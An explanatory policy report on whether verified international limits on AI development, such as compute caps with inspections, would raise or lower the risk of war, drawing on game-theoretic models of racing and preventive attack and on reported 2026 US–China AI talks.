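# Agreed Verification of AI Limits and the Risk of Military Escalation

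## The question and the terms it needs

Agreed verification of AI limits is a form of arms control. Rival states promise to keep some part of their artificial intelligence (AI) development within a limit, and each lets the other check that it is keeping the promise. Treaties on missiles and nuclear material have worked this way for decades. Some writers on AI policy want similar agreements for the most powerful AI systems. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), for example, hold that such cooperation is unlikely to raise the chance of military escalation and may lower it. The opposite worry is that inspections could reveal targets to a rival, or that a finding of cheating could start the conflict the agreement was meant to prevent.

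Compute is an obvious thing to limit, because outsiders can count chips and data centres more easily than they can monitor ideas. Compute here means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI systems.

### Why a government might consider force

The fear starts from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In AI, the imagined advantage comes from systems that break into networks faster than anyone can repair them, or that take over AI research itself, so that a lead of a few months widens instead of closing. Whether AI can give any state such an advantage is an open question, but for the risk of war, what leaders believe may matter as much as what is true. President Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026 that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China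 visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which cited CBS News. SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI. A press-conference slogan is weak evidence of what a government plans for, but this one expresses the belief in question. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was more careful. VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, reported him as saying that the United States is ahead and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

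A state that expects to lose such a contest has a motive for preventive attack, which is an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, is made in the belief that the enemy is about to strike. The state has a motive for preventive attack even if the rival has done nothing hostile, because it can compare fighting today, while the two sides are roughly matched, with living later on whatever terms the stronger side chooses. The rival can promise to be generous once it is ahead, but nothing would then hold it to the promise.

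That motive alone is far from enough to produce a war. The expected shift in power also has to be large, and force has to be able to stop it. If the rival can rebuild a ruined data centre within months, or has already copied its best model to a dozen other sites, an attack achieves little and still invites retaliation. Fear of attack also gives the leading state reason to hurry and to hide what it is doing.

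### Steps of escalation

Military escalation here means a move to a more violent or more dangerous form of conflict. Four steps are enough for what follows, each with an invented example:

- Covert sabotage: one state's agents slip code into a rival's data centre that quietly corrupts the training of a new model. The attacker denies everything, and the victim may put the failure down to bad engineering.
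- Open cyberattack: a state cuts the power supply to its rival's largest AI site and makes no secret of having done it.
- Conventional strike: missiles destroy a data centre or a chip factory and kill people who work there.
- Nuclear use: after such strikes a government concludes that the next attack will disable the system through which it commands its nuclear weapons, and fires while it still can.

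The order is rough, because a cyberattack that disables hospitals could kill more people than a missile that hits an empty building, and a government could skip steps. Not every move begins with a decision to attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA interviewed, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Her colleague Kyle Chan gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The victim of such an accident may well mistake it for an open attack and respond as if it were one.

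How this would happen in practice is poorly understood. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council complained that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or worsen a war.

The steps do not include racing, in which a state speeds up its AI development mainly to reach very powerful AI before a rival does. Racing is competition, and whether it makes violence more likely is part of what needs testing.

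### Verification, monitoring and enforcement

Suppose two states agree not to train any AI system with more than a certain amount of compute. One of them photographs the other's new data centres from orbit and estimates their size from the cooling equipment on the roofs. This is unilateral monitoring, which means watching a rival without its consent, using satellites, spies or intercepted signals. Verification is any method of showing whether a party is keeping obligations it has accepted, such as letting inspectors count the chips or read records of how they have been used. Enforcement means measures that penalize a party for breaking an agreement, such as sanctions, sabotage or bombing.

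People often confuse verification with enforcement. A state with good verification but no means of enforcement could see a rival pulling ahead but not stop it. If it enforced the limits based on poor monitoring, it could bomb a state that had kept its word.

That last mistake begins with a false alarm, a finding of violation against a state that is complying. The opposite mistake is to miss a breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limit. Checks have to catch a breakout within the response window, the time in which the other state can still respond before its position is lost. If a cheating state needs ten months to turn a hidden data centre into an irreversible lead, and inspectors find the site after four, the other side has six months left to act. If they find it after eleven, the other side can no longer recover its position.

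More intrusive checks should shorten the time to detection, but checks thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal what a rival needs to attack, such as the location of the important machines or the weak points in their security. This is the transparency–security trade-off, and it is the main reason for restricting what inspectors may see.

This report concerns checks that are both limited and agreed. Checks are limited when the parties restrict their scope in advance, say to counting chips at declared sites, and agreed when the inspected state has consented to them. A check can have one property without the other. If a powerful state threatened to bombard a weaker one unless it opened a single data centre to inspectors, the check would be limited but imposed. Two friendly governments could also agree to give each other's inspectors free access to every laboratory, with almost no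 limits. Limits mostly affect how much an inspection exposes, while consent affects whether the inspected side helps or obstructs, and what the other side can infer about its intentions from its acceptance. Evidence about one property therefore does not automatically apply to the other. Consent also comes in degrees, since a government that signs under threat of sanctions has consented less freely than one that proposed the treaty.

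### The three courses

A claim that verification lowers the risk of war needs a baseline. The right baseline is a world in which rival states turn down an agreement but still have AI programmes and watch each other's, rather than a world in which nobody builds powerful AI.

One alternative is racing, in which each state relies on its own speed for safety and on unilateral monitoring to learn what the other is doing. Another is deterrence by threatened sabotage, in which each state warns that it will cripple any rival's bid for AI dominance. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The third is a verified agreement, in which states accept a limit and consent to checks on it.

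In practice, states can combine these courses. They can race up to an agreed ceiling, and they can back an agreement with the same sabotage that deterrence relies on. The useful question is therefore whether the two sides are less likely to escalate when they have agreed checks than when they must guess what the other is doing.

### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to limit their AI development. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported a proposal for a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. According to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), China's commerce ministry called these talks the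 two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed them within their trade negotiations, which are an unusual setting for anything resembling arms control.

Both governments published written commitments after President Xi's state visit to Washington that week. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version a day later. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the AI passages of both. In the American version, the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to set up a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents. The Chinese version is nearly the same but uses "AI" instead of "SI" and "in November" instead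 of "by November".

Neither passage provides for any checking, since neither sets a limit or gives one side a way to find out whether the other has concealed an incident. The channel's purpose is also vague. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Even a channel that met his conditions would carry only what the sender chose to report. It might well serve a useful purpose by keeping an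 accident from looking like an attack, but it would not show that either side was staying within a limit.

Neither leader signaled much interest in limits. Before the summit, Trump wrote of super intelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China's position was the same; Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote afterwards that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", in a post that Stan quotes.

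In a November speech in New York, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) and Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) gave matching accounts. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

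The Chinese account gives less detail. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi asked for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. VOA did not find the understanding in any written statement released after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that China's foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems, and asked whether human approval of a whole operation would be enough or whether a human would have to confirm each attack. Until the governments settle that, an inspector would have nothing definite to look for. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how it would monitor compliance.

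Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI on 20 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the US radio network NPR, found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The AI dialogue was due to resume on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but accounts of any outcome are hard to find. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A shared duty of that kind would at least give the two sides something to verify.

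The two countries kept competing throughout, though they have agreed to keep a line of communication open. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. Contacts between the two armed forces have grown, and working groups met in Washington and Shanghai in November to discuss crisis communication and unsafe encounters. But a memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished at the start of December, partly because of disagreement inside the US administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

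### Why the evidence is indirect

No two rival powers are publicly known to have a verified agreement on AI. Researchers therefore cannot compare crises between states with and without one, so they have to test each part of the claim separately, using evidence from other settings.

Formal models of war and of AI races show whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, and which assumption it depends on. For example, a model might show that inspection prevents war only when it detects cheating quickly, but that result doesn't provide an estimate of how quickly actual inspectors would detect it. Engineering studies of AI verification can help estimate that speed and identify what a given check would expose, though a technically sound check is useless if governments refuse it.

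Experiments can isolate cause and effect because researchers decide who is monitored. But their subjects are mostly individuals playing for small stakes, not cabinets deciding whether to bomb a data centre. Statistical studies of arms races and conflict cover real states and wars, but they have a selection problem. Governments that accept inspection may already be on better terms, in which case inspection and peace would be correlated even if inspection had no effect.

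Past arms inspections show the whole sequence of suspicion, access, dispute and response, and documents sometimes record what leaders thought at the time. But there are few cases, and they concern things like reactors and missiles, which can't be copied the way AI models can. Proposals for enforcing AI agreements are even further from being tested, but they can show where a plan depends on threats that a government might not carry out, or that might provoke the war they are supposed to prevent.

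## The argument that agreed checks lower the risk of war

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) mainly argue that no country serves its own interests by racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They make the claim about war in two sentences near the end, in a passage on verification and enforcement. They write that cooperation using "limited and agreed-upon" verification and enforcement is unlikely to increase the chances of military escalation, unlike racing and deterrence, and may reduce those chances insofar as it also builds trust and benefits the parties.

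The authors ask readers of the preprint to cite the published version, but there does not seem to be one yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still cited the preprint as unpublished in October 2026.

### What the argument assumes

Two sentences leave a good deal unsaid. With the rest of the paper filled in, the reasoning has four premises:

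- Racing to AGI makes military escalation more likely.
- Checks that are limited and agreed do not provoke either side.
- Cooperation builds trust and gives the parties shared benefits.
- States that trust each other and share benefits are less likely to fight.

The passage contains two conclusions of different strength. The first, that an agreement is unlikely to raise the risk of escalation, requires little more than the premise that such checks do not provoke anyone. The second, that an agreement may lower the risk, also requires either that trust and shared benefits have the hoped-for effect or that there is a race the agreement would prevent.

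Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue at length only that racing is dangerous. Besides the motive for preventive attack, they describe three ways in which AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike. Autonomous drones could do serious damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, or could disable command systems. Better intelligence analysis could reveal where submarines and missiles are hidden, and a government that merely suspects its own can be found might put its forces on hair-trigger alert. Commanders who rely on AI may have so little time to decide that a hotline call comes too late.

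These risks don't require a race, but according to the paper, a race makes them worse because governments in a hurry have less time to calm a crisis or negotiate. The risks that exist without a race also limit what an agreement could achieve. A cap on the compute used to train the largest models would directly affect the motive for preventive war, but the two sides could still improve their drones and submarine-hunting software under the cap.

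In their later paper, Rendall and colleagues are more cautious about predicting preventive war. They argue that policymakers have no experience of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not destroy a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They still think a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

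An agreement could be safer than a full race but no safer than the looser competition it replaced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not believe in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers released many frontier models for anyone to download. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would answer that this competition may not stay loose, because a country that fears a race can cause one by starting to race itself.

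The paper offers almost no direct argument for the premise that agreed checks do not provoke anyone. The closest it comes is a contrast with deterrence, under which a government that wrongly believes its rival is training a forbidden system may fire missiles at the data centre. Under an inspection agreement, the same mistake would presumably lead to a request for access, at least at first. Consent probably helps too, since a government has less reason to treat inspectors as spies if it has invited them in. But the paper acknowledges the trade-off between transparency and security in a footnote, and describes revealing as little as possible beyond compliance as a central research challenge.

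The phrase "insofar as" makes the argument conditional on its premise about trust and benefits. The authors list areas where rivals could cooperate, including safety techniques, ways to prevent severe misuse and help for societies in adapting to AI. They also cite the Cold War, which is good evidence that rivals can cooperate. But rivals may cooperate only where some trust already exists, and one refused inspection could leave them more suspicious than if they had never signed an agreement.

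### Four versions of the game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the choice with a small game. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back, and each outcome has a value to each state in "utils", arbitrary units of how much the state wants it. The game is the same from both sides, so four numbers describe it. The authors revise these numbers three times as their argument proceeds. The last column, which they do not calculate, shows how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before holding back becomes the better choice.

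| Version of the game | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| After counting the risks of racing | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty brings only a tie |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than one third |

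The racers' payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Racing gives a side 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races.

The value of mutual racing then drops from 2 to 1, to account for the catastrophes that racing makes more likely. Besides war, these include losing control of the AI, misuse by the winner, and too little time for safety research. Racing is still the better choice whatever the other state does, so the danger alone does not change what a selfish state should do. The value of racing alone stays at 4, which is a little odd because a lone racer can lose control of its AI too. Lowering that number as well would have helped the argument.

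The payoff from racing alone does fall at the next step, from 4 to 3, but for a different reason, which is that the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dominance may require a very large lead, which is hard to keep when rivals can steal the leader's model or attack its data centres. Racing alone is now worth no more than mutual restraint. This is awkward for the argument about war, because the less governments believe in a decisive advantage, the less reason they have either to race or to attack a rival that does. Anyone who finds this part of the paper persuasive should worry somewhat less about preventive war.

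Finally, mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. The stated reasons are that cooperation and deterrence both limit the risks of racing, and that cooperation may also reduce the risk of military escalation. The result is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, and otherwise prefers to defect. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together, but will each settle for a hare if they doubt their partner.

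The last version therefore isn't evidence that cooperation lowers the risk of war, because that claim is one of its assumptions. The result also depends heavily on the claim. If inspections caused enough quarrels to push the value of mutual restraint below 3, say to 2.5, racing would again be the better choice whatever the other state did, and the two states would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

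### How much trust restraint requires

In a stag hunt, the right choice depends on what the rival will do, which no government knows for certain. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. With the final numbers, restraint is worth 5 if the rival holds back and 0 if it races, so its expected value is 5*p*. Racing is worth 3 if the rival holds back and 1 if it races, so its expected value is 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is the better choice when 5*p* is greater than 1 + 2*p*, so *p* must be above one third.

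More generally, let *L* be what a state loses by holding back while its rival races (the value of mutual racing minus that of holding back alone). Let *G* be what it gains by holding back when its rival does too (the value of mutual restraint minus that of racing alone). As long as both are positive, restraint is better when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

If mutual restraint were worth only 4, *G* would fall from 2 to 1, and a state would have to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back. If it were worth 3, *G* would be zero. Restraint would then do only as well as racing if the rival were certain to hold back, and worse if there were any doubt.

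Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on anything except the order of the numbers. The order shows that the threshold is below certainty, but not where it is. If falling under a rival's domination were much worse than they assume, so that holding back alone were worth −20 instead of 0, the order would stay the same, but a state would have to be more than 91 per cent sure that its rival would also hold back. The threshold could also be lower. In a footnote, they raise the possibility that human extinction is much worse than a rival's dominance, but do not pursue it. If that made mutual racing worse than holding back alone, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival that was certain to race.

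Checks don't have to be perfect to raise a government's confidence in its rival's compliance above a threshold of one third. Suppose a government is 20 per cent confident that its rival is complying, and that inspectors clear 95 per cent of complying states but also 30 per cent of cheats. A clean report would raise the government's confidence to 44 per cent, which would not be enough if the threshold were one half. The same inspectors could also do harm. If the government began 80 per cent confident, a report of cheating would lower its confidence to 22 per cent, below even the lower threshold, although more than one in five such reports would be a false alarm.

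### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racers' own assumptions and conclude that governments face a stag hunt. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should be afraid to race.

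A superintelligence would have to defeat a nuclear power's deterrent to dominate it. Other nuclear powers would therefore see a project to build one as a threat to their existence, and might decide that a limited strike was less dangerous than letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which a country might race without this risk. Its rivals might not realize what is at stake, but then they are not racing, so there is no reason to race against them. It might keep the project secret, but something so large would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem either, because rivals will keep up if they can steal the research and will have more reason to attack if they can't.

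A country that got through all this could still lose control of its superintelligence. A decisive advantage is most likely if AI improves extremely fast, which would also leave safety researchers the least time to keep up. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have an overwhelming advantage over everyone else in their country, so a race to protect liberal democracy could end up destroying it.

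Katzke and Futerman call the resulting game a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their version, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. (Their text fits their table only if the column player's value comes first in each cell.) With these numbers, a state would hold back if it thought there was more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival would too. They do not calculate this threshold, but they conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still allow cooperation.

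An example in the same paper points to a much higher threshold. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not, and considers that just as disastrous. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government concerned with its own survival would go ahead. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build one. The example leaves out the risks of war and of political upheaval at home. If those raised the danger of building from 10 to 30 per cent, the government would need to be more than 70 per cent sure, which would still be difficult for a rival without agreed checks.

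The argument is much less persuasive to people who reject its assumptions. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, other countries can probably keep pace, and no country has much reason to race or to bomb the leading one.

### Can enforcement be both limited and very strong?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their claim about escalation conditional on limited enforcement. But a few lines earlier, they write that enforcement would need to be "very strong", and perhaps sensitive to rather small deviations, because a cheater might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

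A penalty can be both "limited" and "very strong" if the first term describes its kind and the second its severity. The parties could agree in advance on severe economic sanctions, which is the paper's own example, and rule out the use of force. This could work well against a state with only a modest amount to gain from cheating. In the game, a penalty that cut the value of racing alone from 3 to 2 would lower the threshold to one half, even if mutual restraint were still worth only 3. The paper could then have arrived at a stag hunt without assuming anything about how cooperation affects war.

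Sanctions are much less useful against a state that expects to dominate everyone, because they take time to hurt and a state that had won could force the others to lift them. To deter such a state, its rivals would have to be able to stop the breakout before it succeeded, probably by sabotage or force. Penalties for small deviations would make matters worse, because inspectors looking for smaller violations can more easily mistake ordinary activity for cheating.

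Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when states believe their survival is at stake. But they think strong enforcement is unlikely to be necessary, because leaders who understood the dangers of a race would not want to start one. They suggest that the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". If they are right, peace would depend partly on the fear of war, as it does under deterrence.

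The claim that cooperation is unlikely to raise the risk of escalation is most plausible when cheating is not very tempting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that verification and enforcement become more important if racing ahead is more attractive than they suggest. But if it is much more attractive, enforcement may have to be so strong that it no longer meets their condition.

### The rival that cheats

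The best reply from those who favor racing is that a state which holds back is exposed to a rival that only pretends to. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) think that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest, but they report the objection that the United States would fall behind if it stopped while China continued. They cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than 53 billion dollars in investment. The institute warned that a unilateral halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

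Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, adds that a country well ahead of its rivals could slow down at the critical moment to make its AI safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The American government would also have to care enough about safety to give up part of its lead, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

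Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue instead that no rival is certain to race, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to do so because it has less to fear. This is plausible if the rival acts out of fear, but it doesn't apply to a rival that feels perfectly safe and wants the advantage for itself. Katzke and Futerman exclude such rivals by assuming that states want security, not expansion. Real rivals are also unequal, unlike the players in these games. Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which the leading state has good reason to pause, but the trailing state uses the pause to try to overtake it.

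The objection is weaker against a verified agreement than against a unilateral pause. A state that discovers cheating early can restart its own programme, so holding back alone is less bad than the tables assume. If early warning raised the value of holding back alone from 0 to 0.5, the threshold in the last version of the game would fall from one third to one fifth.

That depends on discovering the cheating within the response window. Rendall and colleagues say a key issue is whether states would accept the amount of monitoring an agreement needs. They also expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, which inspectors of large data centres would miss. They are more hopeful about joint research on AI safety, which they think might succeed even if other initiatives fail. The limits that make checks acceptable to an honest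 state also help a state that cheats. If inspectors may count chips only at declared sites, a cheating state will put its other chips elsewhere.

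## Models of preventive attack and what inspection changes

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, each state can race or hold back, but it cannot attack the other or offer it a deal. Political scientists have built models of war that allow both attacks and deals. These models make it clearer when a government would bomb a rival's programme and when an inspector's report could change its mind.

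### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so however a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree on that outcome in advance. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops rational governments from doing so.

Fearon gives the example of two players dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player, and both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. Fearon calls the set of such deals the bargaining range, and it widens as war becomes more costly. A government's belief that it would gain from a war is not enough to explain why the war happened. Something must also have kept the two sides from finding a deal in the range, or from trusting each other to keep it.

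One such obstacle is that states have private information and a reason to lie about it. If both players are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but a state can gain by exaggerating its strength or by hiding it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russia's forces than Russia had about Japan's. Japan might have won concessions by sharing what it knew, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and a convincing explanation would have revealed the plan of attack.

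Fearon also shows why statements alone do little to help. If a state loses nothing by announcing how strong it is or what it would fight for, it will choose whichever announcement gets it the best terms, true or not, so its rival learns nothing and the risk of war stays the same. Announcements carry information only if they involve a sacrifice that a bluffing state would avoid. Mobilizing troops meets that condition, but it can also start the war. An inspection report is different because the inspected state does not write it. The incident channel that the United States and China have agreed to set up is closer to an announcement.

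### The promise a rising state cannot make

Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states would attack each other because of a stag hunt, since they could talk. He takes the motive for preventive attack more seriously, and traces it to a commitment problem in which a rising state cannot bind itself to be moderate once it is strong. The problem arises even if each side knows exactly what the other wants and how strong it is, and even if the declining state never expects the rising one to attack.

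*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) works out how large a shift in power must be to make war the better choice for the declining state. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two evenly matched states share benefits worth 100 a year. A war would give everything to the winner but permanently destroy a fifth of it, so each state can expect half of 80, or 40 a year, from fighting now. Next year, one state's chance of winning will rise to 80 per cent. It could then expect 64 a year from fighting and would accept no less in a peaceful deal, leaving at most 36 for the other. The declining state therefore does better to fight now.

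The rising state could try to prevent the attack by handing over the entire 100 this year, but it can do that only once, and the declining state would lose 4 in every later year. If the declining state values next year's benefits at more than about 94 per cent of this year's, it will still attack. If the rising state's chance of winning were going to increase only to 70 per cent, the declining state could keep 44 a year and would have no reason to fight.

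Powell's general condition for war is

δ*M*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

*M*₁ is what the rising state can secure by fighting, and *M*₂ is what the declining state can. *B* is the value of all present and future benefits, and δ is the weight states give the next period relative to this one. The left side measures how much power the rising state gains from one period to the next. The right side is the amount that peace saves, which is what remains after each state gets as much as it could by fighting. War follows when the shift in power is larger than the saving.

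For very patient states, this simplifies to

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys 10 per cent, an increase of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 20 per cent, the increase has to exceed 25 points. If it destroys half or more, no increase is large enough.

That last result is mildly reassuring about full-scale war between nuclear powers, which would probably destroy far more than half of what they were fighting over. But a government that expected a strike on a few data centres to stay limited would expect much smaller losses, and could decide that a fairly small shift in power justified the strike.

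The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size, because the left side of Powell's condition covers only one period. If a rival's power grows slowly over twenty years, states can keep adjusting their deals. They would have no time to do so if an AI system improved itself within weeks.

### What information can and cannot fix

Better information does not solve the commitment problem. The states in Powell's model have complete information about each other and still fight. If an inspector reported that a rival was about to pull ahead, the report would confirm the other state's reason to attack.

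A limit on the rival's growth addresses the problem, and Fearon notes that a rising state can have an interest in limiting its own strength, since that may avert an attack. He interprets the old European custom of "compensation" this way. When a state gained territory, the other powers expected it to let them gain some too. But a promise to stay within a limit is no more credible than any other promise unless the other side can check it. Inspection provides that check, and it wouldn't have to be perfect. With the numbers above, undetected cheating that raised a rival's chance of winning by less than 25 points would not be worth a war, so inspectors could miss small advances as long as they caught large and rapid ones.

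Powell warns that learning more about an opponent can also lead to war. Britain made concessions to Germany in the 1930s while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the British government became increasingly confident that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede, and Britain went to war later that year. An AI inspection that showed beyond doubt that a rival was preparing a breakout could also lead to war.

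Powell finds the same mechanism in wars that begin because striking first gives an advantage. A government that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the opponent. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, patient states cannot keep the peace when a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if it is struck first. Inspections that exposed weak points in a rival's AI sites could create such an advantage.

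Racing can also give states a motive for war besides the fear of falling behind. Powell considers states that can deter each other only by spending heavily on their armed forces year after year. Patient states may then prefer to fight if war would destroy less than they together spend on deterrence. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or towards dictatorship. An agreement that reduced this spending would weaken the motive. The argument fits AI rather poorly, however, because data centres, unlike missiles, can earn back what they cost.

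All these models are better at showing how a war could happen than at predicting whether one will. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and fewer wars occur than in models where states know the shifts in advance. Fearon says that fear of Russia's growth made Germany more willing to risk a war in 1914, but that it is hard to blame the war on that fear alone.

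Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object instead that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless it destroys one of the states. The same doubt applies to strikes on data centres that a rival can rebuild, since the attacker would later face the same choice against a more hostile opponent.

### Attacks on hidden programmes

In the models described so far, power shifts by itself, as it does when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts result from a decision to invest in weapons. If a rival can see that decision perfectly, there is no war, because the state knows the rival would attack before the weapons were ready and so does not start building them. If the investment might go unnoticed, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival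 knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

In this situation, both sides have to be unpredictable. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) describes an earlier version of Debs and Monteiro's model in which one state sometimes builds and the other sometimes attacks. If the first state never built in secret, its rival would have no reason to attack, so building would become safe. If it always built, its rival would attack every time, so building would be pointless.

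Debs and Monteiro's result is the best theoretical support for the claim that agreed checks prevent war. A state that secretly exceeds a compute limit has made the kind of decision they describe, and inspectors could reveal it. But in their model, peace depends on the state holding back for fear of an effective attack by its rival. The result therefore gives little reason to expect peace when an agreement is backed only by sanctions, or when the state's AI has been copied too widely for an attack to stop it. It also assumes perfect transparency, which no real inspectors can provide.

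In Bas and Coe's own model, one state already has a new weapon and another is trying to get it, with some chance of succeeding in each period. Everyone knows the second state's programme exists, but the first state cannot see how much progress it has made. The first state attacks only if its advantage is worth more than the two sides' combined losses from a war and the second state is likely enough to succeed soon.

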